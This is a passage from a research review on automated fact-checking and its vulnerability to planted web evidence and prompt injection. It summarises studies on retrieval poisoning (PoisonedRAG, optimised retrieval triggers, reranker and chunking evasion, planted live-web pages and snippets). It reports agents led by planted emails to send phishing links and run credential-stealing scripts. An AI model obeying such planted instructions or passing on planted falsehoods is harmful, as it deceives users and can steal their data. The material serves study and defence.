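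Similarity to the wording of reference evidence is a poor measure of whether evidence is good. When two sets of annotators worked on the same claims, their question-and-answer pairs scored only 0.22 against each other, so much good human evidence would have failed. In the 2024 contest, human ratings of how much reference evidence each system had covered had almost no correlation with the automatic score (0.005, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). One system's evidence contradicted the reference by giving different numbers, yet scored well because the wording was similar. A planted page that changed one figure in a true account could pass for the same reason.

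In 2025, Akhtar and colleagues replaced METEOR with Ev2R. In Ev2R, a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks which of them the system's evidence supports. The system's evidence passes if it supports more than half of them. Ev2R's correlation with people's ratings of coverage is about 0.4, which is higher than METEOR's but still moderate.

### Recent results

| System and model | Claims | Evidence | Result |
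|---|---|---|---|
| SkillCheck, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AVeriTeC development set, 491 claims | Stored documents | Accuracy 76.9%, macro-F1 47.7% |
| DEFAME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same 491 | Stored documents | Accuracy 73.9%, macro-F1 46.2% |
| ProFact, Qwen2.5-7B | AVeriTeC development set | Stored documents | Accuracy 70.2%, AVeriTeC score 48.0% (METEOR) |
| InFact, GPT-4o | 2024 contest, 2,214 claims | Stored documents | AVeriTeC score 63% (METEOR) |
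| CTU AIC, Qwen3-14B | 2025 contest, 1,000 claims | Stored documents | AVeriTeC score 33.2% (Ev2R) |
| OpenFC, trained from Qwen3-8B | Six test sets | Open web, with date limits and fact-checking sites blocked | Average accuracy 70.4%, macro-F1 63.3% |

The first two rows are directly comparable. Chen and colleagues built SkillCheck by adding written guidance to DEFAME. They based the guidance on the guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, and the model chooses which parts to consult at each step. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points across four models, and most of the benefit came from guidance during the search for evidence. Even the best version has a macro-F1 far below its accuracy because it does poorly on the rarer labels.

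Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, tested ProFact on the same development set with the same kind of stored evidence, so its accuracy is roughly comparable with the first two. They trained small models with rewards for the right verdict and for questions and answers that resembled the annotators'. When they trained the version in the table without the rewards for questions and answers, its AVeriTeC score fell by 17 points, but its accuracy fell by only 7.4. The rewards and the score both use METEOR, so part of the score's improvement may come from learning to write like the annotators.

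The contest results do not show that fact-checkers became worse between 2024 and 2025, because the organisers introduced newer claims, changed the evidence measure and required every system to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. OpenFC's average isn't comparable with the other figures either, because Wang and colleagues combined several test sets and used live search.

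In 2025, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with either of the two rare labels. Some teams had stopped their systems from using these labels, which lowers the overall score only slightly when most claims are false. But a careful checker would need these labels when planted pages contradict genuine ones.

### Confidence and abstention

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 80% confidence on 100 claims, about 80 of those verdicts should be correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

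$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, n is the total number of verdicts, acc_b is the group's accuracy and conf_b is its average confidence. If the 100 verdicts above were the only group and 70 were right, the error would be 0.1.

A system can also abstain when the evidence is weak. Researchers then report coverage, the share of claims the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. In Yang's test of Evidence Chain Evaluation, the agent, running on GPT-5.4, answered 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right, for a coverage of 93.7% and a selective accuracy of 97.8%. If the six abstentions count as wrong, its accuracy is 91.6%.

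Abstaining had no visible benefit in this test. The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 claims and made two mistakes, the same number as the agent that abstained. Its calibration error was also lower, at about 0.010 compared with the agent's 0.051, although Yang's calculation counted every abstention as wrong. The claims were probably too easy to show whether abstaining helps, since GPT-5.4 got 92 right without any search.

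### Comparing stages, model sizes and roles

A correct verdict can hide poor work earlier in the pipeline. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, therefore compared 16 models at each stage on 400 claims that required several facts. Each model split the claim, summarised search results, and wrote a verdict with a justification. A panel of four language models then compared the models' work two at a time and produced about 13,000 judgements. Lin and colleagues turned these into ratings of the kind used in chess, where the chance that model a beats model b is

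$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

and R is a model's rating. OpenAI's o3 came first with 1,320 points and DeepSeek-R1 second with 1,128, so the formula gives o3 about a 75% chance of winning a comparison between them. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the right verdict on 66.5% of claims but came fourth in the ratings. DeepSeek-R1 was right on only 55.1%.

These rankings show that better-looking work does not always come with more accurate verdicts, but they depend partly on the judges' tastes. The panel agreed with human experts on 75 of 100 sampled comparisons. The evidence stage was also a limited test of searching, because the software used the claim itself as the search query and passed on only the title and snippet of the top result.

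Lin and colleagues also took 85 claims that every model had judged correctly and reversed their meaning. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some drop was inevitable because they had selected only claims with perfect results, but one this large suggests that models that judge a familiar claim correctly don't always judge its opposite correctly.

Developers can also use more computing power on each claim. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared a larger model, repeated readings by a small model, and a division of labour between several roles. They gave every design the same evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, so search played no part in the comparison. The evidence mixed the annotators' answers for that claim with answers written for other claims. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims and 45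 with each of the two rarer labels, so always answering "refuted" would be right 35% of the time.

In the design with several roles, called a Tribunal, two language model roles quote evidence for or against the claim. Software checks that each quotation appears in the source, and a language model acting as auditor judges what the quotation shows without knowing which side it was meant to support. The software then derives a verdict from the findings that remain, or abstains if there are none.

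| Design | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Definite verdicts, and share correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 9-billion-parameter model | 186 | 203 (75%) | 3,754 |
| One reading, 27-billion-parameter model | 156 | 146 (81%) | 3,824 |
| Majority of five readings, 9-billion model | 196 | 212 (77%) | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, 9-billion model | 164 | 166 (78%) | 17,244 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. The larger model from the same family did worse because it answered "not enough information" more often, for 151 claims against the smaller model's 93. Its other answers were right slightly more often than the smaller model's. The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims. Using the smaller model's own verdict whenever the Tribunal abstained gave 195 correct answers, almost the same as the five readings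 and at a similar cost.

These gains of about three percentage points are small, and reordering the passages alone changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues used compressed models with reasoning mode switched off, so a larger model with other settings might do better.

Using a larger auditor, or one from a different family, didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. In an earlier test with retrieved pages, one model filled every role, and all 22 of the Tribunal's wrong verdicts were on claims that the same model also got wrong in a single reading. Adding roles therefore doesn't necessarily add an independent check. Checking quotations can confirm that a source contains the words, but not that they are true.

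Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the answers to other claims. The designs they tested still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct from memory, but the supplied evidence didn't justify them.

### When the evidence is damaged

Most accuracy tests assume that nobody has tampered with the evidence. The stored AVeriTeC documents include irrelevant pages and some unreliable ones, but nobody wrote them to deceive the systems under test. A high score therefore can't show how a system would perform against an attacker who published pages to exploit its weakest point.

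Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, relaxed this assumption by deliberately damaging the evidence. The study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence was a professional fact-check, from which another model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then deleted sentences at random, deleted those most relevant to the claim, replaced sentences with unrelated ones, or altered details in the most relevant sentences. Shah applied each kind of damage at two strengths, 40% and 70% of the affected sentences.

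Altering details in the evidence did the most harm, as it can point the model towards the wrong answer rather than just leave it with less information. Llama's reported accuracy on English claims fell from 80% with undamaged evidence to 22.1% at the lower strength of alteration and 16.8% at the higher. Deleting relevant sentences at the lower strength reduced it only to 55.8%. In German, the lower strength of alteration cut accuracy from 70.5% to 30.5%, whereas replacing sentences with unrelated ones left it at 66.8%.

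The language of the claims affected scores even when the evidence was undamaged. Llama scored 24.7% on Greek claims and 17.9% on Romanian claims. Machine-translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%, still well below Llama's score on the original English claims.

These percentages are hard to interpret. None of the claims were labelled "supported", so a model could do well by answering "refuted" whenever it was unsure. Shah writes that accuracy covers only the refuted claims, but the percentages correspond to counts out of all 190 claims. Accuracy may therefore have fallen mainly because the models answered "refuted" less often.

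Shah's edits also differ from an attack. Shah put the altered text straight into the context, so it didn't have to compete with other pages in a search. An attacker would tune the edits to produce a particular verdict, but Shah changed details without doing so.

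## Theory: why models follow instructions found in data

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. An instruction on a web page therefore reaches the model as tokens in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

Developers separate the parts of this sequence with role markers, special tokens that show where each part begins, such as the user's message or a tool's result. In training, the model learns to use the text after a tool marker as information without obeying instructions in it. But the marker is only a clue to how the model should treat the text, and nothing stops the text from influencing what the model does next. If something did, the model couldn't use the text as information.

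Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role markers can be a weak clue for the model. They put identical text inside different markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. When they gave the model text whose style didn't match its marker, the classifiers mostly predicted the role that the style suggested. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In another test, rewording planted text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

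### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers use parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, the database flaw that prompt injection is named after. Suppose a library's website looks up books by author. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before it fills the blank, so if a visitor types a command, the database only searches for an author with that name. This works for any text, including attacks the programmer didn't anticipate.

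In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can try to add a distinction between instructions and data by labelling the data, training the model to give it less weight or scanning it for attacks, but the model doesn't inherently make that distinction. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using. On this view, developers should limit the damage a confused model can do, and avoid using one where they can't accept the remaining risk.

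The argument describes current models well, but the lack of a built-in boundary doesn't prove that a model could never learn one. David C says only that injection may never be fully mitigated. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, said in a talk that nobody had found a complete fix as of June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

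The comparison also fails because the library should never run a visitor's text as a command, while an agent often should follow instructions it finds, such as the documentation for a tool it has to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a ban on following any instruction in data would therefore be too restrictive for many tasks. Someone would still have to decide which instructions the agent may follow.

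### Defining injection and measuring separation

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define an attack in terms of two tasks. The user wants the target task, which has an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The attacker wants the injected task, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. Without an attack, the model f receives the user's instruction joined to the data, and returns

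$$f(s^t\oplus x^t)$$

where ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The attacker uses some method A to turn the data into a compromised version, and the model returns

$$f(s^t\oplus\tilde{x}),\qquad \tilde{x}=A(x^t,s^e,x^e)$$

The attack succeeds if the application carries out the injected task instead of the target task. For example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years of experience with a programming tool, and the applicant has added a line to the résumé telling the model to print "yes". Here $s^t$ is the manager's question, $x^t$ is the original résumé, $s^e$ is the instruction to print something and $x^e$ is the word "yes".

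The Alderwick page with the request for the word "marmalade" fits this definition only loosely, because the model does both tasks. The page with the wrong date doesn't fit, because it has no injected task.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat the model g as having one slot for instructions and another for data, and place a short extra request, called a probe, in each slot in turn:

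$$\operatorname{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\;D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here s is the task, d the data and x the probe. D measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two placements of the probe, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined the two slots would score 0 if the probe ended up in the same place both times.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues use probes whose answers contain a telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

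$$\widehat{\operatorname{sep}}(g)=\frac{\text{probes answered only in the instruction slot}}{\text{all probes answered in the instruction slot}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear in the instruction slot, and 20 of those 80 when they appear in the data slot. It leaves the other 60 unanswered in the data slot, so its separation score is 60/80, or 75%.

Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 such examples. Better prompts raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped to write the test. Further training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also lowered the share of probes they answered in the instruction slot, where they should answer them, from 67.8% to 50%. The test may have understated the models' ability to separate instructions from data, because it put the data in the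 user's message, which models are trained to follow. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even a high score today would be an average over harmless probes, while an attacker can search for text that works.

### What the impossibility results prove

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that particular kinds of defence can't be perfect. They cover different parts of a pipeline, and none of them predicts how often real attacks will succeed.

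Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider only the model. They assume that instructions and outside text pass through the same internal representations, that nothing enforces a record of where each came from, and that the same computation decides whether to refuse a request or call a tool. They require these decisions to depend on the meaning of outside text and never on its wording or encoding.

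The proof begins with the problem of working out where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess from the model's internal representations is wrong with probability

$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 if the two kinds of text never look alike inside the model and 0 if they always do. With a TV of 0.9, the best guess about which kind a text is will be wrong 5% of the time. The model therefore has to rely on what it learned in training. But developers can train it on only a finite number of wordings, and good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others.

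This proves that training gives no guarantee, not that every such model will fail. The overlap between the two kinds of text is an assumption for the layers where the model makes its decisions. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would also meet the requirement, so meeting it does not show that a model resists injection.

The theorem doesn't apply if software outside the model authorises tool calls. Pant and colleagues also exempt *ASIDE* (2025), a design that gives a token a different vector depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. That exemption seems too generous, because the model can still follow orders in a piece of text even if nobody can forge the label that shows where the text came from.

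In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't do three things at once: leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a harm score between 0 and 1, and only scores below 0.5 are safe. The program must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

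A computer has checked the proof, but one prompt exactly on the line matters little in practice. Bhatt and colleagues can show that a whole region stays unsafe only if the harm score rises steeply enough near the line. The result also assumes that prompts form a continuous space, and it covers only this component. It does not apply to filters that reject bad prompts outright, changes to the model, or checks on its output.

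*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can't reliably reject harmful prompts if it runs much faster than the model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

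The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that harmless prompts vary a great deal. It shows that there are some possible models that no fast filter can protect, but the model it constructs is artificial. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked contrived have later led to real thefts. They also prove that when it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful, a filter on the model's output can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. Their results cover filters placed around a model, but not changes inside it.

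*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) puts no limit on how long a filter may run. It proves that, if the model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide which outputs are forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a rule against certain phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would ever delete a file, so any filter for the second rule will make infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes could still be rare, since the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. The theorem also applies only to judging the text in advance. Software that monitors the program as it runs can enforce the rule exactly by stopping the program the moment it tries to delete a file.

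*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, applies similar reasoning to the whole agent. It equates predicting an agent's actions on arbitrary input with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, so the survey concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. That conclusion is too strong because the equivalence requires unlimited memory and steps, whereas a system such as DEFAME stops after three rounds. Researchers can also estimate failure rates by testing, without predicting every case.

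A simpler result covers the whole system, including any filters and checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. In one situation the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has made it up. If the agent has exactly the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both:

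$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine request}}=1$$

An agent that pays 90% of genuine requests of this kind will also pay 90% of the matching fakes. Better training can't change this, and a human clerk with the same information would have the same problem. Asking the department head would solve the problem, because the genuine request and the fake would then look different. The theorem doesn't prove that every system faces such a pair, and it doesn't establish how common the fakes are.

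The false approval is phrased as a statement of fact, so looking for instructions is a poor way to detect it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

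### Whether imperfect separation is good enough

These results don't rule out a model that resists nearly every planted instruction. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two open models refused the harmful requests under all five kinds of injection. Training models to separate instructions from data could make failures rare enough for many uses. However, the failure rate depends on who chooses the text. A model that fails on one page in 10,000 is very reliable on ordinary pages, but an attacker who finds a page that works can publish it many times.

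Resisting planted instructions can also make a model less useful. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes tests of 48 combinations of models and defences on tasks such as translation, where the model should process a planted instruction as ordinary text. The model that best preserved the text did so 96.5% of the time but resisted only 47.8% of injections. The most secure defences resisted 99.3% of injections but preserved the text only 71% to 74% of the time, largely because they suppressed untrusted text. A fact-checker with such a defence could lose a quotation it needs because the quotation contains a command.

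A model trained to resist injection could also fail to report an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing injections and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attacker wanted. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, but a version trained to resist injection flagged 54.6%.

The other reply is that a system can be safe even if its model isn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model like an untrusted program in an operating system, with separate software checking each action against fixed rules. These checks work whatever the model does, as does removing one of the three conditions for data theft. However, the rules are hard to write for an agent whose tasks change between requests.

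### Why false evidence would remain

A fact-checker can't check anything if it ignores what its sources say. Even a model that never obeyed an instruction in a retrieved page would therefore have to take account of the page's statements, such as the false date for the Alderwick footbridge.

The argument about the refund applies here too. The bridge may have opened in 1931, with an attacker publishing pages that say 1913, or it may have opened in 1913, with the pages that say 1931 being mistaken. If the search returns the same pages in both cases, the fact-checker will call the claim that it opened in 1931 false equally often in both. It could answer "conflicting evidence" instead, which avoids a wrong verdict but suits an attacker who only wants to create doubt. Limiting the system's actions doesn't help, because the harmful action is giving a verdict, which is the fact-checker's job.

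Warning the model about unreliable sources has a similar drawback. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) reports that defensive prompts made all ten tested models more resistant to planted evidence but made their answers less useful.

To tell the two worlds apart, the fact-checker needs evidence that the attacker couldn't have written, such as a 1931 newspaper in a library's archive. A digital signature would help less, because it could prove that a page came from the town council but not that the council had the right date.

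## Experiments on getting planted text retrieved

A false page about the Alderwick footbridge does nothing until a pipeline retrieves it. To succeed, an attacker has to get the page into the model's context, and the page then has to change the model's answer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write the chance of success as a product:

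$$\Pr[M]=\Pr[E]\cdot\Pr[M\mid E]$$

E is the event that the planted text reaches the model, and M is the event that the final report mentions what the attacker wanted. If E happens half the time, and M follows in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed passages to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k for a chosen question. The generation condition is that a model reading the passage gives the attacker's answer.

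An invented ranking for the question "When did the Alderwick footbridge open?" shows how the first condition works when k is 3:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town council's history of the bridge (1931) | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| Planted page (1913) | 0.84 | – | 2 |
| Newspaper article on the bridge's anniversary (1931) | 0.82 | 2 | 3 |
| Museum page about the old ferry (1931) | 0.79 | 3 | 4, left out |
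| Walking guide (no date) | 0.65 | 4 | 5, left out |

The planted page needed a score above 0.79 to be retrieved, and it replaced the museum's page. The model now reads two genuine passages that say 1931 and a planted one that says 1913, so it may still answer correctly. Three planted pages scoring above 0.86 would leave the model with no genuine evidence.

Making a passage easier to retrieve can make it less likely to produce the attacker's answer. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of questions, the retriever selected them every time, yet the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions in one dataset. They therefore built each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one, written by GPT-4, to state the false answer with plausible background. In the version that required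 no knowledge of the retriever, the first part was the question itself.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three standard question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each question, they added five planted passages to a database of 2.7 million to 8.8 million genuine texts, and the retriever passed the top five texts to the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

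These figures are dated because all eight models are obsolete, but later researchers still use PoisonedRAG as a baseline, including against fact-checkers. The design also favoured the attacker, because the attacker planted five passages and the retriever passed on only five. On Natural Questions, 96% of what the models read was planted. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever passed on more passages than the attacker had planted. It also succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against a simple agent that wrote its own searches.

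### Why planted instructions are harder to retrieve

A planted instruction can be harder to get retrieved than a planted false statement. A false statement about a bridge is on the same topic as users' questions about that bridge, but an instruction to end every answer with "marmalade" has a vector far from that of any question a user is likely to ask. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added a planted instruction to 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search tests, and tried 100 questions on each. The instruction never appeared in the top five results. Many earlier experiments had avoided this problem, for example by having the user ask about the "latest email" and making that email the planted one.

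Chang and colleagues solved it by dividing the planted text in two. The attack fragment carries the instruction, and the trigger fragment, usually about ten tokens long, exists only to get the text retrieved. For an attack fragment D and a question q, they look for the trigger x that maximises

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,D)\big)$$

where ∥ means joining the two fragments, and E and sim are the embedding model and the similarity score from before. A program tries many candidate triggers and gradually concentrates on the kinds that score well. In one test, adding a trigger raised an instruction's similarity to the question from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

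The attacker must be able to add one item to the collection and submit text to the embedding model, up to 150,000 times in the default set-up. With OpenAI's embedding model this costs about $0.21 per question. The attacker also needs a good idea of what the user will ask, but not the exact wording, as rewording the questions lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10% on most collections. The attacker doesn't need to see the other documents, the language model or the inner workings of the embedding model.

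Retrieval was nearly perfect on seven of the 11 collections with triggers of five to ten tokens. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it typically exceeded 80% with about 15 tokens. Repeating the user's question, as PoisonedRAG does, succeeded only about 20% of the time on ArguAna. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured the match by the score of the fifth-ranked genuine document. (In the Alderwick example, where k is 3, the equivalent is the museum page's 0.79.) This score averaged 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed. Attacks are therefore easier on questions that few genuine documents address.

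Newer and larger embedding models were no safer. On a collection of financial questions, triggers built for each of eight models got the planted text retrieved by that model 90% to 100% of the time. Triggers were less reliable on models they weren't built for. Those built for the other seven models worked on OpenAI's only 0% to 30% of the time, so an attacker benefits from knowing which embedding model a system uses.

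To test complete attacks, Chang and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron, which researchers have long had as a public archive. They wrote ten questions that one employee might ask about the mailbox and planted one email for each. The most effective version combined the trigger with the user's question. It put the planted email in the top five at least 98% of the time, but what happened next varied widely:

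| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Make it send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Make it pass on the planted instructions | 18% | 64% |
| Make it send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Make it run a script that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| The same script, with a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

Since retrieval almost always succeeded, these differences come from what the agents did with the email. GPT-4o seldom ran the script when working alone, but a team of agents based on it usually did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from a teammate. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But replacing the language model wouldn't fix the retrieval problem, which lies in the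 embedding model.

### Chunking, reranking and keyword search

Many working systems do more than compare vectors. Yang, Liang and colleagues (*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, 2026) added a reranker that reads the question and each candidate passage together. They trained it only on ordinary examples, and added the user's question to every candidate so that passages already containing it had no advantage. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and the success rate of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%.

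This protection worked mainly against the older attacks. When Yang and colleagues wrote false passages in a style that rerankers score highly, 63% of attacks succeeded without access to the reranker. Small changes to individual characters, chosen using the reranker's scores, raised this to 72.2%. A single passage of that kind worked for 58.6% of questions.

Cutting documents into chunks can also separate the part of a passage that gets it retrieved from the part that contains the false answer. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 84% to 93% of the time with plain vector retrieval, but only 12% to 17% with chunking and reranking. Nie and colleagues then designed passages in which each chunk made sense on its own and ranked well, and these succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. They built these passages using models from the same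 families as the target's, but a real attacker might have to guess those families.

Another option is hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with a keyword score. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that this cut the success rate of 50 attacks tuned to vector search from 38% to zero. Attacks tuned to both vector and keyword search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. On Wikipedia text from FEVER, all 25 attacks failed with every retrieval method tested, whereas Chang and colleagues had achieved near-perfect retrieval on FEVER's collection. The studies used different attacks and measured different outcomes, so a collection that resists one attack may not resist another. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang and colleagues did not test reranking or hybrid search, and acknowledged that these could weaken their attack.

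### From a database to the live web

All of these researchers added their text directly to a collection. On the web, an attacker has to publish a page, wait for a search engine to find it, and outrank other pages. Search engines rank pages by the site's reputation and the links to it as well as by wording, so matching the question closely isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that businesses spend more than $80 billion a year trying to rank higher.

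Search engines also tend to group near-identical pages, so five copies of a page may take up only one place in the results. In PoisonedRAG's databases, a filter for exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. A pipeline may then filter the search results by source, as DEFAME does when it excludes fact-checking sites.

PoisonedRAG's 97% and Chang and colleagues' near-perfect retrieval therefore don't show how often an attack through live search would succeed. They are more informative about collections that outsiders can add to directly, such as a mailbox, though even there a reranker could change the result. Findings about what a model does after reading planted text carry over better to other systems, provided the model and the accompanying passages are similar.

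In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless false claims on subjects with little or no competing material, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. They published one page for each claim on the live web and asked three AI search products about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the page's content or linked to the page.

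| Where the page appeared | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, indexed automatically | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, 31% of the 504 answers used or linked to the planted page. Google indexed the pages in the first two groups within two days, but AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach the established site. Guerra and colleagues collected the answers in the table 25 days after publication, so the unsubmitted pages might have appeared later. Submitting a page to Google is free, so the difference between the second and third rows offers little protection.

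The choice of site mattered far more than how the page was written. Adding statistics, citations and a summary had no detectable effect, although only ten pages lacked them. False claims attached to a recent event did best and conspiracy theories did worst.

Of the answers that used or cited a planted page, 27% included a warning or some hedging, so the 31% is not the share of users who would be misled. The figure also does not apply to well-covered subjects, where a planted page would have to compete with genuine ones. The test most closely matches the situation of a fact-checker looking into a brand-new rumour.

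An attacker can avoid most of the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, treats this as a separate kind of attack from publishing new pages. Zhang and colleagues studied this attack using research agents, which run many searches and write a report. Across 176 questions, 17% to 23% of the web addresses that three agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same pages kept coming up, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a topic.

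Zhang and colleagues then added as few as 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one such page. The altered snippet reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented product or business. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 22% to 39%.

The researchers changed the search results in their own software rather than posting anything online. The figures therefore don't account for the chance that a moderator would delete the comment, or that the search engine would never show it in a snippet. Removing all user-written pages from the results stopped the attack but made the reports worse. It would also hamper a fact-checker, which may need to read the Reddit thread where a rumour began.

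## Experiments that mislead fact-checkers with false evidence or reworded claims

A fact-checker can be harder to mislead than a simple question-answering system. It may split a claim and search for each part, so it may never retrieve a planted passage that matches the whole claim, and it often finds genuine evidence that contradicts the planted text. Researchers have built attacks to overcome both difficulties, some of which plant false evidence while others reword the claim and leave the evidence unchanged. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also counts rewording as an attack on evidence because it changes what the fact-checker finds.

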